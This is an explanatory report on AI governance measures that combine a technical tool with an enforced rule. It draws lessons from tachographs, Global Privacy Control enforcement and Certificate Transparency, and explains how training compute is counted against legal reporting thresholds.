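# AI safety measures that need both a technical tool and an enforced rule

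## What the tool does, what the rule does and what enforcement adds

Many proposals for making artificial intelligence safer combine a technical tool with a legal rule. The tool produces evidence, such as a count of the computing power used to build a model, a signed record of where a photograph came from, or proof of a customer's identity. The rule requires someone to produce that evidence, show it or act on it, and makes someone else responsible for penalising those who refuse.

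In this section, a technical artifact is a thing that records or proves a fact about an AI system, its output or its user, such as a log, signature, document or identity check. A rule is a binding duty to make, keep, show or act on an artifact, so a company's voluntary pledge does not count, however detailed. An enforcement body is an organisation with the power to check compliance with a rule and penalise violations. A paired measure is a safety measure that consists of an artifact and an enforced rule about it. This definition does not imply that each half is useless without the other, and for some measures one half may be useful alone.

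### Five steps, and a lorry

The tachograph is an example from outside AI. It is a device in the cab of a lorry or coach that records speed, distance and driving time. The European Union limits how long professional drivers may drive, to protect road safety, working conditions and fair competition between hauliers, and tachograph records provide evidence of whether drivers comply. The tachograph is the tool, the EU's regulations are the rule, and national inspectorates enforce them.

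For any measure of this kind to work, five things have to happen:

1. Someone makes the artifact.
2. The artifact reaches the person who relies on it.
3. Someone can check that it is true.
4. Someone has the authority to act on a breach.
5. A breach costs more than compliance.

The EU's tachograph regulation covers the tool, the rule and enforcement, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes must carry a tachograph. Inspectors may read its data at any time, and newer models send data to roadside equipment, which helps officers choose which vehicles to stop. Much of the regulation is meant to keep the record accurate. Designated bodies approve each type of device, only approved fitters may install it, and seals protect the vulnerable connections. Each device must be inspected at least every two years, and no one may falsify or destroy the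 data. Member states appoint officers with legal powers and must set penalties that are "effective, proportionate, dissuasive".

Enforcement is less consistent in practice. Member states must check at least 3% of the days that drivers work. In 2021 and 2022 the EU average was 4.7%, but six countries fell short of the 3% minimum, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Officers found about 3.03 million offences, 12% of which involved faulty operation, misuse or manipulation of the recording equipment. In two years, the number of officers trained to read digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and their sets of reading equipment fell from 13,031 to 8,336. Member states therefore had less capacity to carry out checks, although their legal duty to do so had not weakened.

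The effect of penalties is easier to see in the United States. In December 2017 its truck safety regulator began to require electronic logging devices, which replace a driver's paper logbook and are harder to falsify. Enforcement was light until April 2018, when penalties for driving without a device went up. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, EHS Today, 2019) reports that before the mandate, inspectors found intentional violations of the working-hours rules in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators. That fell to 8.0% under light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement. The device and the limits on hours were the same in both periods, so the penalties probably explain much of the second drop, though some drivers may have taken a few months to adjust. Violations then levelled off at 5 to 6%, which the researchers attribute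 to roadside inspections being so rare that drivers can still profit from cheating.

The US government had estimated that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes a year, but crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* describes the full study, which covers four million inspections and uses eight large carriers as a control group. After the mandate, single-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for speeding, tailgating and other unsafe driving. Drivers who could no longer exceed the hours limit seem to have driven faster instead. The five steps secure compliance with whatever the artifact records, which may not be the result people wanted.

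### How a measure can be incomplete

A tool can exist with no rule behind it. More than 9,000 vehicles in Britain already carried tachographs by 1972, according to Commercial Motor's *Tachograph spec unchanged until 1980* (1972), years before any legal duty to use them. European law required the device in most heavy goods vehicles, and Britain accepted that law when it joined the Community. But in 1977 Parliament approved only voluntary use, so operators with something to hide could leave the device out. In February 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Britain was in breach of its treaty obligations. The transport secretary, William Rodgers, told Parliament that the government had "reluctantly concluded" that it must accept the ruling, according to Hansard (1979), the official parliamentary record. Use of the tachograph became compulsory in January 1982.

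One detail of that episode does not fit the five steps well. A week after Rodgers's statement, an MP asked him what sanctions a member state would face for ignoring the Court. His full answer, also in Hansard, was "There are no formal sanctions." Britain still complied, so a breach can evidently have consequences that no statute lists, at least for a government that has to keep dealing with its neighbours.

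A rule can also exist without the tool it needs. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and companies were to show compliance by following technical standards. The two standardisation bodies responsible missed their 2025 deadline. Keeping the original compliance date of August 2026 would have left firms with obligations and no agreed way to meet them, according to eTrade for all's account of why the EU delayed the rules. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes a less visible effect than the delay. When specifications arrive late or never, providers certify their own systems against general legal language and so decide what compliance means.

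A measure can also have both a tool and a rule but lack a working enforcer. Forkast reported that, as of late 2025, twelve EU member states had missed the deadline for appointing their AI Act authorities. In other cases, a body exists but has no authority to enforce the rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the jurisdictions had set up an AI safety institute or an equivalent body to evaluate AI systems, but none of these bodies had a named duty to monitor breaches of outright prohibitions. That includes the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Nine of the 144 organisations with some role in governing AI across the twenty jurisdictions were dedicated AI regulators.

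Sometimes the enforcer has the authority but cannot tell a true record from a false one. Basel II, an international framework for bank capital, required large banks to disclose their internal risk models. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) reports that regulators lacked the technical skill to judge whether the models did what the banks claimed, and links this gap to the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis had many other causes, so the example is better evidence that regulators lacked the skill than that this contributed to the crisis.

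American truckers' electronic logbooks have a similar weakness. According to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*, manufacturers certified their own devices, and some re-registered devices that the regulator had already revoked. The regulator announced a new vetting process after removing 25 non-compliant devices in a single year. In sworn declarations, drivers at one 200-truck fleet described an editing service that gave them extra hours on demand. An edited log looks as tidy to a roadside officer as an accurate one, and Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* reports that inspectors struggle to detect this kind of fabrication.

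### The four cases

Four AI measures raise these problems in different forms.

Compute reporting is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule sets a compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which the developer's legal duties begin.

A content credential is a cryptographically signed record of a media file's origin and edits, in the format of the industry coalition C2PA. Rules may also cover watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content for software to detect, and AI labels, which are notices to viewers that AI made or altered the content.

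A model card is a developer's description of a model's uses, tests, limits and risks. A card that covers a whole deployed product is often called a system card. The rule for these cards concerns whether developers must publish them, what goes into them and who may check their accuracy.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice from banking, involve finding out who a customer is, screening them and watching for misuse. A company that sells access to a model through an API, the interface other software uses to send the model requests, can run the same checks. The rule would require the company to know who its customers are.

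### Where the idea comes from

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether anyone followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed moving from principles to "verifiable claims", falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. The report grouped the ways of supporting such claims into three types. Institutional mechanisms, such as outside audits and the sharing of incident reports, shape people's incentives. Software mechanisms, such as audit trails, give evidence about a particular system. Hardware mechanisms concern the physical machines and include a precursor of compute reporting, a recommendation that at least one AI laboratory estimate in great detail the computing power behind a single project. The report also described model cards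 as something future auditors could build on.

The report's ten recommendations address developers, researchers, funders and standards bodies, and none calls for legislation. But the report says that being able to verify claims would not be enough on its own, because some important claims cannot be verified and because developers' incentives need oversight from governments and standards organisations. It also says that private audits should complement government regulation, never replace it. Brundage and colleagues draw a comparison with air travel, where passengers' trust in an aircraft rests on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it and owes little to the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

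Four years later, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) started from the needs of governance in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They defined technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI, and they catalogued what was missing in a grid. One axis lists six capacities (assessment, access, verification, security, turning goals into concrete requirements, and monitoring the wider field), and the other lists what those capacities apply to: data, compute, models and deployment. They used watermarking as an example of policy moving faster than the technology, because the EU, the White House, the G7 and the British government had all taken it up while it remained unclear whether existing methods could do what policymakers wanted. They also warned against "techno-solutionism", the reliance on technical fixes for problems that are partly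 about values, and said that solving every problem in the catalogue would not solve AI governance. Some of the tools could also do harm. For example, hardware that lets a regulator see into the largest training projects could let someone spy on ordinary users of the same chips.

Work from 2026 focuses more on institutions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors with deep access to non-public information, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation. They grade audits on four levels of assurance and concede that the top two are not yet feasible, so their scheme needs better tools as well as the new enforcer.

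*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) divides twenty mechanisms into those that monitor, verify or enforce. Hardware that enforces a rule by blocking a forbidden use outright would take over part of an enforcement body's work. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, across four settings: domestic regulation, international agreement, industry self-regulation, and marketplaces and platforms. It rates no mechanism as a lever in all four settings, and six as a lever in none. These ratings are judgements made without field trials, but they suggest that a tool's value depends heavily on the institutions around it.

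### Tools that spread without a law

There is a reasonable case against this argument, and some of the evidence comes from trucking. *The Tachograph* (1981), a trade profile, notes that tachographs spread through many countries both by mandate and voluntarily. In the United States, the largest carriers installed electronic logs years before the law required them. They already had very few violations of the rules on working hours, and the mandate hardly changed their record.

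Professional norms and private bodies can play a similar role. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues cited precedents including Fairtrade and organic labels, product testing by Consumer Reports, and a European telecommunications standards institute whose members must license essential patents on fair terms or risk a claim for breach of contract. Gatekeepers such as browser makers can exclude those who don't meet a standard. In AI, the 2026 auditing proposal would use pressure from insurers, investors and public purchasers.

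Harack's most developed argument in *AI Verification* (2026) is commercial. Buyers avoid products they cannot trust, so an AI company may sell more if independent scrutiny shows that it protects customers' data and meets a measured standard of quality. Some of the tools already exist for business reasons. Industry developed confidential computing, which lets a chip process data while keeping them secret, and it is available on recent Nvidia hardware. OpenMined, a non-profit, has used this family of techniques in a demonstration with the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Each side could inspect the code, then run it on private data that neither revealed to the other. Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today for commercial models, though he would not rely on it against a determined great power.

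Some of the examples still depend on law, since a patent licence is worth little without courts and public purchasing is itself a government requirement. A forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scored AI governance instruments and found no voluntary framework that combined substantive provisions with enforcement. But lacking enforcement is close to what "voluntary" means, so the result is weak evidence about whether such frameworks change anyone's behaviour. The trucking data give a stronger reason to doubt that voluntary adoption is enough. The carriers that adopted logging devices early were the ones with few violations, and the mandate had most of its effect on the small operators who had held out. Similarly, a market can reward an AI developer for proving that it behaves well, but it puts much less pressure on a developer whose customers don't ask for proof.

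## How to tell whether a rule made the tool work

When a tool spreads after a law requires it, the law may not be the reason. The tool may have improved in the same year, or customers may have started asking for it. To judge what the law contributed, one has to estimate what would have happened without it.

### A procedure for judging cause

Begin by choosing an outcome, before looking at any results. It should be the behaviour that the measure is meant to change, such as the share of websites that stop selling a visitor's data when the visitor asks. Then make as many of these comparisons as the evidence allows, keeping the tool as constant as possible:

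1. Compare the outcome before and after the rule took effect. If serious penalties began later than the duty, as they did for American truckers' logging devices, treat the two dates as separate tests.
2. Compare the outcome before and after the rule ended, if it did end. The revoked US order on compute reporting allows a test of this kind. A fall suggests that the rule was holding the behaviour up. If nothing changes, companies may have come to value the tool, or they may not have bothered to remove it.
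3. Compare places that have the rule with places that don't, over the same period.

The first and third comparisons are stronger together. Suppose the share of sites honouring a request rises from 10% to 45% in a state with a new rule, and from 8% to 20% in a neighbouring state without one. The neighbour's 12-point rise is a rough estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the rule's estimated effect is 35 − 12 = 23 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the rule, the share would have changed by the same amount in both states, and that the rule had no effect across the border. The second assumption often fails because companies run the same software everywhere. The rule then raises the share in the neighbouring state too, and the calculation underestimates the rule's effect.

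Other changes can look like the effect of a rule. The tool may have become simpler or cheaper. Public pressure may have led companies to act, and because the same pressure often leads to the law, both tend to happen around the same time. The market may also have changed, for instance because a supplier began selling ready-made compliance software.

The number of penalties is also a poor measure of compliance, though people use it as one and could do so with China's penalties over AI labels. Many fines in a year could mean widespread violations, more inspectors or easier detection, while a year without fines could mean that everyone complied or that nobody checked.

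### Two nearly identical signals

Two privacy signals for web browsers come close to a controlled comparison. Many websites let advertising companies collect data about their visitors, and each signal lets a browser object on the user's behalf. Both are headers, short lines of text that a browser sends with every request for a page or image:

```
DNT: 1
Sec-GPC: 1
```

The first, Do Not Track, dates from 2009. Every major browser adopted it, but no government gave it legal force, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking. A California law only required sites to state whether they complied with such signals. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, defined the signal's format in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), but left what a website must do on receiving it to other documents. W3C ended its work in January 2019 because too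 few companies had deployed the standard and it saw no sign that more would.

The second signal is Global Privacy Control (GPC). It asks a site not to sell the visitor's data to third parties, share it with them, or use it to target advertising across sites. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) is a draft standard written to work with laws that make such requests enforceable. Where no such law applies, the draft lets websites interpret the signal as they think appropriate, so they can ignore it as freely as they could ignore Do Not Track.

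California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents the right to opt out of the sale of their data. In January 2021, the state's attorney general told businesses that a Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal was a legally binding use of that right, according to W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC) Legal and Implementation Considerations Guide*. Detailed regulations followed in March 2023. In February 2024, Colorado published a register of binding signals, with GPC as its only entry.

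When a W3C panel reviewed Global Privacy Control (GPC) in October 2026, one member asked how it differed in practice from Do Not Track. A colleague replied that GPC has a law directly attached to it (W3C, *WG New Spec*, 2026).

### The penalties in California

The attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) enforce the rule. The first case, which ended in a settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, came out of a sweep of companies that appeared to ignore GPC, according to the attorney general's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026). In 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut wrote to more companies that seemed not to process the signal (*Attorney General Bonta Announces Joint Investigative Privacy Sweep*, 2025).

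Companies in later cases failed to comply in several ways. Tractor Supply, a retail chain, did not recognise GPC, LexBlog (2025) reports. Disney honoured the signal only on the device that sent it, so a subscriber who opted out on a laptop could still be tracked on a television, according to IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*. The case against PlayOn, which sells tickets for school sports, began with a consumer's complaint, according to Kelley Drye's *California Continues to Actively Enforce Privacy Opt-Out Rights*. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, describes a "Decline All" button that triggered a Meta tracking pixel, a hidden element that sends Meta a record of the visit.

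The dates and sums for these cases come mostly from regulators' publications, including CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* and *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Those for Disney come from Bloomberg Government's *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement* (2026).

| Company | Date | Penalty | Failure involving the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
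| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Did not process GPC opt-outs |
| Tractor Supply | 26 September 2025 | $1.35 million | Did not recognise GPC |
| Disney | 11 February 2026 | $2.75 million | Applied GPC to one device only |
| PlayOn | 27 February 2026 | $1.1 million | Did not honour opt-out signals |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | Ignored browser signals |
| Hertz | 17 November 2026 | $1.55 million | Did not process opt-out signals |

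Most of these cases also involved other violations, so the penalties were not for ignoring GPC alone. Other large penalties under the same law had different causes. General Motors agreed to pay $12.75 million in May 2026, more than all six companies combined, over data from connected cars. Lyft settled for $1.8 million in October because its app offered no way to opt out, according to the attorney general's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). Adding up every fine under the Act would therefore greatly overstate how much GPC has been enforced.

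The orders attached to the fines may matter more than the money. Hertz must test every quarter whether opt-outs work, and it must state how many opt-outs came from browser signals when it publishes figures on privacy requests. On the same day, CalPrivacy ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop all device-based sales of Californians' data to advertising technology companies within 30 days. The ban lasts until Filson can certify that it meets a detailed list of obligations. Filson was fined only $217,987 because it had shown that it could not pay a multi-million-dollar fine.

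### Whether websites comply

The most detailed measurements come from Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*. Their software visited 11,708 sites through a California connection, sent each one the GPC signal, and checked four standard records that sites use to note or announce a visitor's opt-out. In December 2023, 3,226 sites showed signs of selling or sharing data and used at least one of these records. Of these, 1,411 (44%) opted the visitor out in every record they used. The figure was 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April.

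These percentages leave out about two-thirds of the sites that seemed to sell data, because those sites used none of the four records. Hausladen and colleagues estimated that the law's opt-out duty covered between 4,465 and 5,929 of the sites they had crawled in December. The 1,411 compliant sites would be only 24% to 32% of those sites. The true share may be higher, since some sites honour the signal in ways that outsiders can't detect.

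An earlier study had found that 12% of sites respected GPC in August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement. The 12% and 44% figures describe different groups of sites, so the rise doesn't show that the penalty increased compliance. The earlier researchers identified the sites under the law by looking for a "Do Not Sell" link on the homepage. From January 2023, sites that honoured automatic signals no longer needed the link, so this method stopped working. The same amendment raised one of the law's thresholds from 50,000 consumers to 100,000. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) estimates that this removed about 24% of the companies previously covered.

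*Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) used a different sample, made up of sites very likely to fall under the law, and found GPC support on 239 of 911, or 26%. All these studies found that compliance was far from complete, but they can't be combined into a trend because their samples differ.

The three crawls by Hausladen and colleagues all used the same method, and enforcement of the amended law began on 29 March 2024, between the second and third. The change from 43% to 45% is therefore a rough before-and-after comparison, but it came too soon after enforcement began and is too small to mean much. A single publisher can shift the total. For example, 41 sites owned by the newspaper company Lee Enterprises opted visitors out in February but not in December or April.

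Five of the six penalties in the table came after the last crawl, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the recent wave of enforcement has worked. Later evidence suggests that many companies still ignore the signal. The Markup (2026) reported in April on an audit by the firm webXray that pointed to possible "industrial-scale noncompliance". WebXray has an interest in such findings because it markets its auditing tool to lawyers who bring privacy cases (Pixel Envy, *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*). Aziz and Wilson (2026), academic researchers without that interest, found a similar problem in *One String to Rule Them All*. In their four web crawls, opt-out signals got lost on their way to advertisers, and advertisers failed to respect users' choices.

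Adoption figures look much better, but they show only that people send the signal and that many sites acknowledge it, not what happens to the data afterwards. GPC's editors told W3C that more than 385,000 websites had declared support by August 2026. They also cited Amazon, which received about 349.5 million opt-out requests in 2025, most of them from browsers with GPC turned on.

### What the comparison cannot prove

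The history of Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control (GPC) fits the view that the law made the difference. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* reports that 94% of participants in a survey said they would turn GPC on, so user demand does not seem to have been lacking. Browser support does not explain why GPC got further, since every major browser adopted Do Not Track, while Hausladen and colleagues name only Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox among the browsers with GPC built in.

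But the tools differed somewhat. Do Not Track allowed a second value for users who accepted tracking, optional extra characters, a system of exceptions for individual sites, and a way for sites to report their own behaviour. GPC has one value and no extensions. The request it sends is also narrower and uses terms that match American privacy laws, so a company's lawyers can more easily tell what compliance involves.

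Ease of use can matter a great deal even when the law is the same. In April 2024, 68% of sites that used a consent cookie from OneTrust, a company that sells compliance software, recorded the opt-out in that cookie. Only 15% of sites that used the California or US-wide sections of the Global Privacy Platform string, a newer and more complicated format from the advertising industry, recorded it there. Sites that pay for compliance software may care more about complying, so the format probably does not explain the whole gap. But the gap is large enough that GPC's simplicity could account for some of its advantage over Do Not Track.

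Timing also makes GPC and Do Not Track hard to compare. By the time GPC gained legal force, many websites had already installed consent software to comply with European privacy law. Do Not Track didn't have the help of such software in its early years. It also has no compliance rate to compare with GPC's 44%, since W3C's closing note records only that deployment was insufficient.

*Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) compared websites loaded with the GPC signal off and then on, and found 30% fewer persistent tracking cookies with it on. This shows that some sites respond to the signal, but not why. To isolate the law's effect, researchers would have to send the same signal to the same sites from California and from a state where it has no legal effect, ideally before and after the rule began. Even then, the difference between the states would probably understate the law's effect, because earlier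 research has found that California's opt-out rules influence how sites treat visitors from states with weaker laws.

Legal force probably explains why many sites act on GPC at all, but the size of its effect is unknown. *SoK* states that GPC "succeeds where DNT failed by being legally enforceable". That is probably right about adoption, but it overstates the rule's success, since more than half of the measured sites did not fully follow it.

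### Certificate Transparency

In web security, private companies enforced a rule without needing a statute. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to an encryption key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files. If an authority gives a criminal a certificate for the bank's name, by mistake or on purpose, the criminal can impersonate the bank without the browser detecting it.

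Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible. It usually works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
3. The authority embeds the receipts in the certificate.
4. The visitor's browser checks the receipts when it connects to the site.
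5. The owners of website names, or services working for them, search the logs for certificates they never requested.

The logs are structured so that tampering can be detected. A log computes a hash of each certificate, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the certificate changes. It then hashes these fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. Removing or altering an old entry would change that final fingerprint, so anyone who kept an earlier one could detect the change. Proving that a certificate is in a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

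Google's *Certificate Transparency* lists the stages in which its browser, Chrome, introduced the requirement that certificates be logged. From January 2015 the requirement applied to "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. Unlogged certificates of this type lost their special status, but visitors saw no warning. From June 2016 Chrome rejected new certificates from the authority Symantec unless they were logged. It then extended the requirement to all publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018.

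Chrome now blocks the connection if Certificate Transparency information is missing, and the visitor sees a full-page warning with the error code `ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED`, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*. The requirement does not cover certificates from an organisation's own private certificate authority.

The browsers apply this rule to large and small issuers alike. In March 2023 they rejected more than 150,000 certificates issued within one week. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) lists twelve affected brands, including DigiCert, Microsoft and Amazon Trust Services, and warns that their customers' sites might not load in Chrome, Safari or Edge. Governments have to comply as well. A US government page, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, explains to federal agencies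 how to check that their sites meet Google's rule.

A browser maker counts as an enforcement body because any certificate authority that wants to sell to the public must in practice follow its rule. Certificate Transparency is evidence that a tool can work without a statute, but not that it can work without enforcement.

The rule's staged introduction would also allow a good test of whether it caused authorities to log their certificates. Researchers could compare how many Symantec certificates were logged between June 2016 and April 2018 with the numbers for authorities that did not yet have to log theirs. Without those figures, the main evidence for the rule's effect is that an unlogged certificate is almost useless on a public website, so authorities have little reason not to log.

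Private enforcement worked here for reasons that won't always apply. The browser already stands between the visitor and the site, so it can check every certificate at the moment of use with almost no extra work. It can also reject a certificate immediately, without an investigation or a court. And a few companies control most of the browsers that people use. GPC lacks the most important of these conditions, because a browser can send the signal but cannot detect whether a company later sells the data from its own servers. Hausladen and colleagues note that even regulators have no way to audit what advertising networks do after an opt-out.

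A private gatekeeper also writes its own rules. Until April 2022, Chrome required every certificate to have a receipt from a log run by Google. O'Brien's *Chrome CT Policy Update* (2022) announced the end of that requirement. Apple sets a separate policy for its own browser, so authorities have to satisfy both companies. The receipts can't prevent every fraud. Hardenize points out that browsers would still accept a certificate if several log operators worked together to hide it. The remedy is further auditing to check whether certificates in real use appear in the logs.

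### Four verdicts

These comparisons lead to one of four verdicts. Each verdict applies to a stated outcome, because the same measure can achieve one outcome but not another.

| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Enforcement made the difference | The outcome improved once someone enforced the rule, or worsened when enforcement stopped, and other changes don't explain most of the shift |
| The tool worked alone | The outcome improved before there was an enforced rule, or improved just as much where there was none |
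| The pair failed | The tool and the enforced rule were both in place long enough to have an effect, and the outcome did not improve |
| Not yet testable | Part of the measure is missing or too new, or nobody has measured the outcome in a comparable way |

It helps to consider the last verdict first, because weak evidence can be made to fit any of the others. The last verdict applies to California's next privacy rule, which will require every browser operating in the state to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027. The rule should greatly increase the number of people who send the signal. That increase would not show that more websites obey it, and the new duty falls on browser makers, not websites.

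Enforcement probably made the difference in getting websites to act on a privacy signal. Do Not Track serves only as the comparison, because no rule ever required sites to obey it. Confidence should be moderate, since the signals differed in design and date. Enforcement also made the difference in getting certificates into public logs, where browser makers enforced the rule.

The American trucking mandate shows why evaluators need to state which outcome they mean. Enforcement made the difference in whether small operators complied with the limits on working hours. For the largest carriers, the tool may have worked without enforcement, or they may have been careful companies to begin with. The tool and the rule together failed to improve road safety, which was the purpose of the rule.

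## How to count training compute and set a reporting threshold

Compute reporting begins with the developer calculating its own training compute. If the total is below the threshold, the developer may not have to report anything to the government.

Training compute is a total, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws on advanced AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly spells out the unit in legal thresholds as "floating-point operations per second".

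### Two ways to get the number

The first count needs only the size of the model and the amount of data it learned from:

```
training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
```

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training data. For each token, training takes about 6 operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition to predict the token, and about 4 more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well over the EU threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the US threshold of 10^26.

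Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. If our 400-billion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, training it on the same data would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Using its advertised size would overstate the compute eightfold. If the training run repeats data, each pass counts toward the total.

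The second count starts from the machines:

```
training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time
```

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. For example, 16,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 60 days (5,184,000 seconds), perform 16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000, or about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

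If these figures describe the same training run, the two counts differ by 8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the utilisation. The hardware count would be 2.5 × 10^25 at 30% utilisation and 4.1 × 10^25 at 50%. An inspector who has both sets of figures can check one against the other. Here the counts would match exactly at 43% utilisation, which is plausible. If a developer's figures implied 90%, the inspector would have reason to ask for an explanation.

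Chips usually work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips work 4.4 times as fast, according to a commenter in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The hardware formula must therefore use the peak speed for the number format the developer used. California's legal definition counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of its numbers.

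The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept either method and tolerate an error of up to 30%. When a run is near the threshold, an error that size can put it on the wrong side. For example, a developer could estimate 9 × 10^24 in good faith for a run that used more than 10^25.

### What the simple counts miss

Both examples describe pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now do a great deal of further training afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Suppose our model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. Generating the attempts takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on them takes 6, or 1.2 × 10^25. The total rises from 3.6 × 10^25 to 5.2 × 10^25.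 A developer who put only the pretraining tokens into the formula would miss this increase. A hardware log would include it if the log covered the machines that generated the attempts, which may be in a different building from the ones used for training.

Synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another, adds little to the count. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens, it would use 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2% of its own pretraining compute. The bigger difficulty is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", often from synthetic data. A student with 20 billion parameters that trains on 5 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a sixtieth of the compute used to train its teacher, yet the student may have gained much of the teacher's ability.

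The laws treat these steps differently. The EU AI Act's wording is in a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the law, and covers activities meant to improve a model before release. California's wording is in its definition of a frontier model, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces.

| Activity | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|
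| Reinforcement learning | Counts, as a step that improves the model | Counts, by name |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts, by name | Counts, by name |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, by name | No mention |
| Distillation | The teacher's work in writing the data counts; no mention of the teacher's own training | No mention |

The bill New York lawmakers passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. But the governor signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law more closely.

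When one company fine-tunes another's model, meaning that it trains the model further on a smaller and more specialised set of data, California's definition includes the original training run in the total. Even a light modification of a very large model therefore produces a model above the threshold. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute, so a small firm that adapts someone else's model stays outside the law. Under the Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Under California's earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a fine-tuned model needed both a set amount of compute and a cost above $10 million to qualify (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

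### Who must tell whom

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10^25 FLOP, or within two weeks of learning that it will. Providers will usually know in advance, because they reserve machines and assemble data long before a large run begins. The notice must include information showing that the model meets the threshold. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", so the provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The provider may argue in its notice that this particular model doesn't pose systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025.

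It is unclear how many providers have sent a notice. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with the label, but even a complete list would not show which providers notified late or failed to notify.

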